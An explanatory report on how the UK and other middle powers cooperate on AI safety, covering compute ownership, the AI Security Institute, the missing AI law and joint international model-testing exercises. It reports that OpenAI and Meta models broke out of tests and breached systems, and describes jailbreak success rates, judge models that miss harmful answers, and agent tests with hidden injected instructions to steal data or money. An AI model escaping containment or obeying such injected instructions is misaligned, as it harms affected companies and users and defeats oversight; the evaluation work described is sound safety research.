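# How the United Kingdom and other middle powers cooperate on AI safety and governance

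## What is a middle power in AI, and why would it need partners?

A middle power is a state with international influence that is neither the United States nor China. Those two countries have an unusually large lead over the rest in artificial intelligence. American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable systems, American companies own most of the machines that run them, and other countries mostly buy or rent from these firms. In 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Since then the UK and a changing group of other governments have tried to make up for their weak position by jointly testing AI models, signing agreements, holding summits and arguing for common rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government inherited that work in 2026, and in 2027 the UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's large economies.

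### Which countries count

*The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the term "middle power" to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, who used it for states that were not great powers but could stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the new United Nations. There is still no agreed list of middle powers or set of criteria for identifying them.

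The loosest definition in current use comes from Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (Maddox, O’Sullivan and Jenkins, 2026) defines a middle power as "simply a country of international influence that is not the US or China". The UK, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all qualify. They also meet the definition in Chatham House's longer study of AI, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which adds that a middle power cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aims to influence how people develop, use and govern it.

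Some analysts instead define middle powers by resources, and propose cut-offs in population or GDP. Patrick suggests that the category could cover most G20 members below the two superpowers, which would include every country just named except the UAE, which is not a G20 member. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* reports that the World Economic Forum places middle powers below the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. On that ranking the UK and France are great powers, while Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states are not. This is not much help for AI, because permanent seats reflect the settlement of 1945 and the UK and France cannot use their vetoes to obtain chips.

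Patrick also judges middle powers by their conduct. He says a successful one acts independently and has a reputation for solving shared problems and defending international law. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, describes this independence as being "nobody's deputy sheriff". Canada is the standard example because Lester Pearson, as its foreign minister, designed the first UN peacekeeping force during the Suez crisis of 1956. But Patrick notes that no European ally wants to endanger its security ties with Washington, and neither do Canada, Japan or South Korea, so few countries would pass a strict test of independence. India is freer because it belongs to both the BRICS group and a security partnership with the US, but it expects to become a great power and resists the middle-power label. The Gulf monarchies are an awkward fit because, as Oxford Political Review warns, authoritarian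 states may use partnerships with democracies to gain credibility.

France and the UK have resisted the label too, though British ministers now seem more at ease with it. Speaking as technology secretary in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) called for closer work with "other so-called middle power nations". The European Union is not a state and fits none of the definitions exactly, but it has its own G20 seat and can pass laws for 27 countries, so it is usually grouped with the middle powers on AI.

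### Who owns the computers and builds the models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Developers need computing power, or "compute", to train such a model and more to run it for users. In practice, compute means data centres full of specialised chips. Researchers often measure it in "H100-equivalents", which express each chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of the H100, a widely used processor from the American company Nvidia.

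In her April 2026 speech, Kendall said that five companies control 70 per cent of global AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. She gave no source, but her 70 per cent figure is consistent with an estimate the research group Epoch AI had published two weeks before, which put the share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent at the end of 2025. However, she overstated the pace of the increase. By Epoch's estimates, the share rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, so the increase took nearly two years. An Epoch newsletter had rounded that earlier figure to about 60 per cent "at the start of 2024", and Kendall may have misdated it by a year.

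"Control" is also a little strong, because the figure measures ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The ownership estimates rest on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and some have wide margins of error. The main point for a minister in London or Seoul is still that all five owners are American.

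Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's total compute by Epoch's median estimate. Shares by location differ slightly from shares by ownership, since American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China. The remaining 18 per cent or so is spread across all other countries.

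Most of the notable models also come from the US and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the US in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the UK. Epoch AI selects the models by hand and keeps adding to the list, so the counts change. South Korea's science ministry has since given figures of 59 for the US, 35 for China and eight for South Korea for the same year. In March 2026 the top American model led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7 per cent on the measure of quality that Stanford HAI uses. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so a middle power has a second source of supply, though it may not want its hospitals or power grid to depend on it.

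Middle powers cannot catch up in AI alone. In *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. The UK's Sovereign AI fund, launched in April that year, has £500 million. But larger powers also depend on smaller ones. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, concludes that total self-reliance is an illusion for everyone and that smaller states should combine their strengths in the supply chain. Liu's own example suggests some caution about using such strengths as a threat. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea began producing its own.

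### Why governments look for partners

Some of the dangers of AI cross borders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could discover previously unknown weaknesses in software. A weakness in a widely used program exposes users in every country where it runs, and attackers can be anywhere. The UK could check Anthropic's claim because it has an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), ran its own evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, and confirmed the claim. Other models soon showed similar abilities, Kendall said, and open models were following quickly. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that a rise in attacks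 was probably imminent. Few governments have the staff to test every new model themselves, which is a practical reason to divide the work and share the results.

The risk of depending on foreign suppliers became more concrete that same month. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company suspended the models for everybody because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and Bove (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had returned worldwide. The interruption was short, but it showed that Washington could withdraw a commercial product from its allies' citizens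 with one order. Building data centres at home does not remove this risk. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that even in projects sold to partners as "sovereign", the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud systems remain American in origin or under American control.

A government can regulate AI within its territory, but if the companies are foreign, their home government may object and retaliate. The UK has already had this problem with its digital policy. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the US to attract investment in technology and AI. By August 2026, Maddox and colleagues write, the deal was "essentially frozen" because Washington objected to Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules. A larger market gives a regulator more influence. Brookings is scathing about European industrial policy but grants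 that large American technology companies have changed their behaviour because they want to sell in the EU. No single middle power has a market that large, which is the simplest argument for making rules in a group.

Solving these problems requires more than one set of partners. Buying from more suppliers means relying less on the United States, but testing frontier models for dangerous abilities is hard without the cooperation of the American companies that make them. A government that needs to do both has to pursue them at once, and the British position involves many compromises of this kind.

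### Carney's case for acting together, and an objection

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, made the best-known version of the general argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’* (Carney, 2026), he spoke of a "rupture in the world order". The Asian Century Institute's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Davos 2026* (2026) summarises his argument that the old rules-based order had always been partly a fiction, because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. Countries like Canada went along with it because American power also provided things they needed, such as open sea lanes. Carney argued that this arrangement has ended, and that a country no longer protected by rules has to protect itself. But he said that middle powers "aren't powerless" and that together they can build a new order that keeps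 values such as human rights and the territorial integrity of states. He had earlier written of "variable geometry", meaning coalitions whose members change with the issue. Scholars call the small ones minilateral, to distinguish them from bodies open to all states.

The speech won wide praise, though not from Donald Trump. Even *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), a critical essay in Internationale Politik, called it by far the best statement of the case by a Western head of government.

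An essay in Oxford Political Review objects that middle powers' shared conditions do not automatically produce shared interests. It points to their response when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, less than six weeks after Davos, without consulting NATO allies. This was an occasion for middle powers to act as a group, but they issued no common statement. Germany, France and the UK jointly condemned Iran's counter-strikes, while Canada issued a cautious statement of its own. According to the essay, Canada, Germany, Turkey and Saudi Arabia may all dislike depending on a superpower and still want different things, and better-designed institutions will not change that.

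This argument against a standing bloc of middle powers seems right. It has less force against cooperation on AI, for a reason in the essay itself: these states find it much easier to agree on a particular sector than on principles, and Canada's own AI strategy names partners as different as Japan, India and the UAE. A war that involves a state's main military protector is also about the hardest test of solidarity. Patrick also gives a counterexample from November 2025, when the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg and pressed the other members not to sign a final declaration. They adopted one anyway, although signing a declaration requires little of them.

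### What each form of cooperation obliges a state to do

Governments announce very different arrangements under the word "partnership". The table sets out what a state takes on in each.

| Form | What the state takes on | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | An intention to cooperate on listed subjects | Not binding; either side can stop | UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal |
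| Joint test | Staff time, and some sharing of methods and results, for one exercise | None beyond any terms agreed for the test | AI institutes evaluating the same model |
| Declaration | Public support for stated aims | Not binding; breaking it costs reputation | Johannesburg G20 declaration, 2025 |
| Treaty | Specific duties, often including changes to national law | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Pandemic agreement adopted in May 2025 |
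| Investment club | Money or purchases, where members commit them | Depends on the contracts beneath it | Quantum Development Group, 13 countries |

The United States could leave the Technology Prosperity Deal frozen without breaking any legal duty because the deal is a memorandum, which the UK could not enforce. Governments still like memoranda because they are quick. In the UK, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament before ratifying it, but a memorandum does not need this step. Treaties bind only the states that join. This is a serious limit in AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would not directly bind the governments that oversee most frontier developers.

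The pressure an agreement puts on its signatories also depends on more than its legal force. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperate on AI supply chains, and its founding text is a non-binding declaration. But Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters, which tells recipients that signing is a commitment and that they cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. If the US did take that position, the declaration would put more pressure on a small signatory than many treaties do, because the US could withhold chips and market access.

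Investment clubs vary most in what their members commit to. Kendall has proposed that the UK work with like-minded countries on AI as it does in the Quantum Development Group, whose members cooperate on quantum technology and investment in it. Members of such a forum need not commit to spending anything. Brookings wants governments to go further by promising a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and by giving one another's suppliers access. A company can use a signed government order, unlike a communiqué, to secure a loan.

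## How did the UK arrive at its present approach?

Among middle powers, the UK has the best-resourced institute for testing frontier models, but no law obliges developers to give the institute access to their models. Three governments contributed to this arrangement. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it in 2025 and never passed the AI law the party had promised. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, brought the institute into the centre of government and by November was warning that people could lose control of AI.

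### Sunak's turn to frontier risk

In 2023 Sunak set up a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to drive economic growth and make the country a "science and technology superpower", according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. That year his government also gave an initial £100 million to an AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The taskforce was modelled on the unit that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, as Coleman and Lawrence note in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Around the time of the Bletchley summit that November, it became the AI Safety Institute. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* calls the institute the world's first state-backed body dedicated to evaluating the safety of advanced models.

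Developers already tested their own models, but the argument for a public institute was that a government cannot oversee a company properly if all its evidence comes from that company. However, in evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness conceded that much of the official message had been about safety because so much effort had gone into the taskforce and the summit. The witness wished the government could talk about innovation with equal emphasis.

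### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Starmer's government and the United States both declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. Within days the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

"AI safety" and "AI security" can mean quite different things. In 2023 the British government took AI safety to cover preventing and mitigating harms from AI "whether accidental or deliberate", according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, defines AI security more narrowly, as protecting models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people. Under these definitions, a hospital model that works badly for some ethnic groups is a safety problem but not a security problem.

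Rachovitsa reports that AISI revised its public materials accordingly, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removing references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, questioned whether its staff should be studying bias, discrimination or freedom of expression at all. Rachovitsa concludes that the UK took a "sharp turn" away from safety to align itself with Washington, but later events have supported only part of that conclusion.

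### Kendall's two shifts

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, focused mainly on Britain's dependence on others in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, on 28 April 2026. She said the geopolitical settlement of the past 40 years had ruptured. She defined AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence and increasing resilience in areas of national priority, and ruled out self-sufficiency. Britain would keep buying the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, but it would also try to become "an indispensable partner", a country that others need enough to take its interests into account.

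Kendall said this required two shifts. One was to back more British AI companies through the Sovereign AI fund, free use of public supercomputers, faster visas and government purchases. The Ministry of Defence had set aside £400 million for British innovation, including AI. She promised a plan for AI hardware in June and noted that 5 per cent of the world market for AI chips would be worth $50 billion to Britain if the market reached a trillion dollars in the early 2030s. She did not forecast that Britain would win that share.

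The other shift was to work more closely with middle powers. Kendall wanted to invest jointly with them where they share an advantage, and to work together on resilience, including AI security. AISI was her best asset for cooperation on resilience, since many countries wanted to work with it. She insisted that this would not weaken relations with the United States.

Kendall also rejected calls, some of them in Parliament, to pause AI. She said a pause would be "a double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests, because other nations would carry on and exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. This is a convincing argument against Britain pausing alone, which would also achieve very little because British companies build so few of the leading models. But the argument doesn't apply to a pause that the United States and China both joined, which Kendall did not discuss.

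### Burnham breaks up the department

The government broke up Kendall's department that summer. Starmer resigned on 22 June, Burnham took office on 20 July, and two days later the government published *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on departments' new responsibilities. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. The culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. Ministers argued that technology is the foundation of all industry and public services, so a separate department for it makes little sense.

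The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the change, arguing that the old department had only just recovered from earlier reorganisation and that moving responsibilities again would take up time and attention. Labour had, for example, moved the Government Digital Service out of the Cabinet Office in 2024, and it moved the service again in 2026.

Kanishka Narayan, previously a parliamentary under-secretary (the lowest rank of minister) in Kendall's department, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence. He now holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. This is a promotion for Narayan, but it is less clear that it gives AI a higher standing in government. Kendall was a secretary of state with her own department, while Narayan works in two departments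 led by more senior colleagues, Louise Haigh and Jonathan Reynolds, according to the official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). However, he is responsible only for AI and sits closer to the prime minister.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, again modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, to drive overall strategy from the centre. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, and its head is Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors. Coleman, who works in public affairs at the University of Oxford, and Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, think it lacks three things the vaccine unit had: a target number of doses to buy and deliver by a set date, a protected budget, and powers that cut across departments. The AI Taskforce's official purpose is to unlock opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", which gives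 no clear way to tell whether it has succeeded. They propose a single mission instead, to build enough leverage by the end of this parliament to guarantee Britain long-term access to advanced AI.

Safety does not appear in that official purpose, but people from AISI are prominent in the new structure. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

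### What AISI can and cannot do

In an October speech, Narayan (2026) said AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The staff test whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or attack computer systems, whether models can manipulate people, and how well their safeguards hold. By April 2026 they had tested over 30 models.

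Recent funding announcements reveal little about AISI's own budget. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) puts £500 million of new money, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The last two could easily absorb most of the total.

AISI is legally part of the Cabinet Office. No Act of Parliament established it, so ministers can rename, move or close it without asking Parliament, and they have already renamed and moved it. Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models, often before release. AISI then assesses the safeguards and suggests improvements, which the developer may accept or ignore. Developers have some reason to cooperate, because AISI may find weaknesses before criminals do.

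This has worked better than sceptics might have expected. Before the 2024 election, MPs worried about press reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley to provide them. Two years later, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) described AISI as the only non-US body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits the institute with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

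But a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as everyone involved, now including the US government, wants it to. Coleman and Lawrence report that the American export order of June 2026 cut off AISI along with other foreign users. In October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI began evaluating the newest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This wording suggests that the US government had some part in arranging the tests.

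*Guardrails for growth* gives the fullest account of what AISI lacks. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, published it on 18 November 2026. The MPs write that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. If AISI considers a model unsafe and its developer disagrees, the developer can release it anyway. In October, Narayan told companies that they should not release a system whose risks they cannot control, but he could not require them to comply.

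In the same speech he compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for AISI because the first four inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission and had an Act of Parliament to enforce, while AISI has neither power despite having far more experts.

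Critics disagree about how to fix this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on AI and data, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model does harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make AISI the regulator. One argument for keeping AISI separate from the regulator is that a company may show more to a research partner than to an inspector who can punish it. The Commons committee wants to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation even as it asks for legal powers.

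### The missing AI law

Sunak's government chose to rely on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes adaptability as a strength of this approach, but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to carry it out well. The Commons science committee had a similar worry before the 2024 election. Its chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators' powers proved too weak, Computer Weekly reported.

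The next government seemed ready to legislate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and Kyle said Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. ControlAI says the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an independent review, also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. ControlAI has an interest in reading ministers' promises as strongly as possible, but the Tony Blair Institute also described the government as drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. In November 2026, however, the Commons committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

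Ministers have given several reasons for this position. On the day of Kendall's speech, Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that regulators should deal with the great majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under this principle, a hospital that uses AI to read scans answers to the health regulators, whoever built the model. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a minister also argued that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes so fast. In July, Narayan told MPs that AISI already received recent frontier models before deployment, though he accepted that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

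The point-of-use argument fails for harm that a frontier model causes before it has any customers, though it is reasonable for most software. There were clear cases of such harm in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, Meta reported a break-in by one of its own models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. There was no user to regulate in either case. Even a rule requiring tests before release might have applied too late to prevent the break-ins, which is why the Commons committee also wants controls on training and on what developers do with models internally.

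Parliament has been pressing harder since then. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026). The Commons committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt deployment or any duty to report incidents, and suggested that developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm. Ministers' language has also become firmer, but they have not committed to a bill. In a letter to the committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide when legislation is necessary.

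The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest the UK has to AI legislation in progress. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health and energy, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering whether the bill and related rules could also deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. That would help, but the bill's main duties fall on organisations that run services and infrastructure, so they usually wouldn't apply to an AI developer in California.

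A frontier AI law would also have limits because, as the Commons committee acknowledges, most leading developers are beyond UK jurisdiction. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a developer that disliked the conditions could keep the model out of Britain.

### Did Britain turn away from safety?

AISI still works on the risk that a model evades its operators' control, which involves no outside threat or malicious person. Rachovitsa's statement that AISI and its American counterpart "now focus only on security risks" was therefore too strong for AISI, at least by the autumn of 2026. In October the government announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, AISI's directors wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the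 ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage aloud to senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

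The tone also changed within Burnham's government. In September, Narayan had said he worried about models exceeding their instructions, but that it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to make this an existential question (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Burnham told the MPs that the prospect of AI building more capable AI without people had come much closer in recent months. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

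Rachovitsa's criticism is much stronger on fairness and equality. Burnham's four proposed international guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good, but none specifically concerns bias or discrimination. The government can reply that it handles social harms through ordinary law, and Narayan points to his ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. But banning one use does not replace research into whether models treat people unequally, the work that Kyle questioned.

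The retreat on legislation was arguably a bigger change than the new name, and Burnham has not yet reversed it. Two of his guardrails, independent checks and rapid reporting of incidents, address gaps the Commons committee listed. He hopes to secure them by international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with evaluating their models.

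## How do national AI institutes test models together?

AISI also tests models with its counterparts abroad. It belongs to a network of ten government institutes and offices that ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 and finished its first shared guidance in July 2026. Governments have learned more from the exercises about how easily a test score can change than about how dangerous any particular model is. This was mostly deliberate, because the members wanted to see whether they could measure the same thing in the same way.

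### The network and its two names

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. The network is not based on a treaty, so it cannot require a member to run a test or a company to submit a model.

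In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the coordinator's main task for 2026 was to turn what members had learned into detailed guidance.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In the trade press, Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (2025) described the network as the latest of several bodies to drop the word. Both explanations are probably true. The US institute had already dropped "safety" from its own name, and it would have been awkward for it to stay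 in a network that kept the word.

The network's work changed less than its name. It had focused on measurement from the start, and it described its first exercise in 2024 as exploring questions of method rather than producing "novel or safety-oriented results". Its stated purpose has changed more clearly, and it now presents good evaluation largely as a way to build trust in AI so that businesses and governments will adopt it.

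### The first exercise: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The US institute ran a third benchmark in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

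The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that teams got different results on two benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. The network acknowledged that both were probably already too easy to separate the best models, but this mattered little because the teams wanted to know whether their results would match.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Approach to SQuAD2.0 |
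|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American team's. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they allowed the model to write.

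Suppose that a model can solve 96 of 100 problems. One institute lets it write as much as it needs and recognises the final number in any format, so it reports 96 per cent. Another institute cuts the model off after a fixed length, which stops four correct solutions before they reach the answer. Its program also reads "1,200" as "1" in two other correct solutions, so it reports 90 per cent. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so Singapore's real correction of 6.3 points equals about 83 answers.

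After the correction, Singapore and the US, which had used the same eight worked examples, were 0.2 points apart. The UK had used different examples and was 1.6 points below the US. The different examples may explain this small gap, though the margins of error are wide enough that some of it could be due to chance.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed for another reason. The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. The test uses the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Both results are valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, while the British score is closer to what it does when someone simply asks. A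 government worried about misuse should care more about the American score, since a determined attacker will also work on the prompt.

### The second exercise: languages and judges

The network presented its second exercise at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led one part, on languages, which tested two open-weight models: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore ran about 700 prompts in English and, where translations were complete, in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Most of the prompts concerned crime, privacy or copyright. The other 251 were "jailbreaks", which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

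Thousands of such answers are hard to grade by hand, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Here a judge model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then graded the same answers. When the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders accepted, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but they do not reveal which model was which. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. Japan's team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Surprisingly, English did worse on privacy than the best of the other languages.

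On average, the judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The more serious problem is that in Japan's detailed results, every mistake the judge made about safety was to accept an answer that the human graders had rejected. The graders found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the judge rejected only 41 of those. For the other model, it rejected 11 of the 30 answers that the graders found unacceptable. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 90 per cent of the first model's answers were acceptable, whereas the human graders accepted 80 per cent.

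When the judge and the human grader disagreed, across languages, it was usually because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader thought that so much practical detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

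Human graders are also an imperfect standard. A French and an English grader reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright enforcement. Canada's team pointed out that one prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested a copyright safeguard under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. The Malay translation changed a request to "forge" handwriting into a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

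The UK led a smaller strand on hacking, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The teams ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark, in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. Having learned from the first exercise, they agreed on prompts and software before they began, which saved time later.

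### The third exercise: agents, tools and repeated attempts

Results from the third exercise came out in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. The exercise tested agents, which are AI programs that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. Nine members took part. The United States was not one of them, although the hacking tests used the US institute's version of Cybench.

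Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something criminal and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's data or money, which the agent was supposed to ignore. In the rest, the request was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real consequences.

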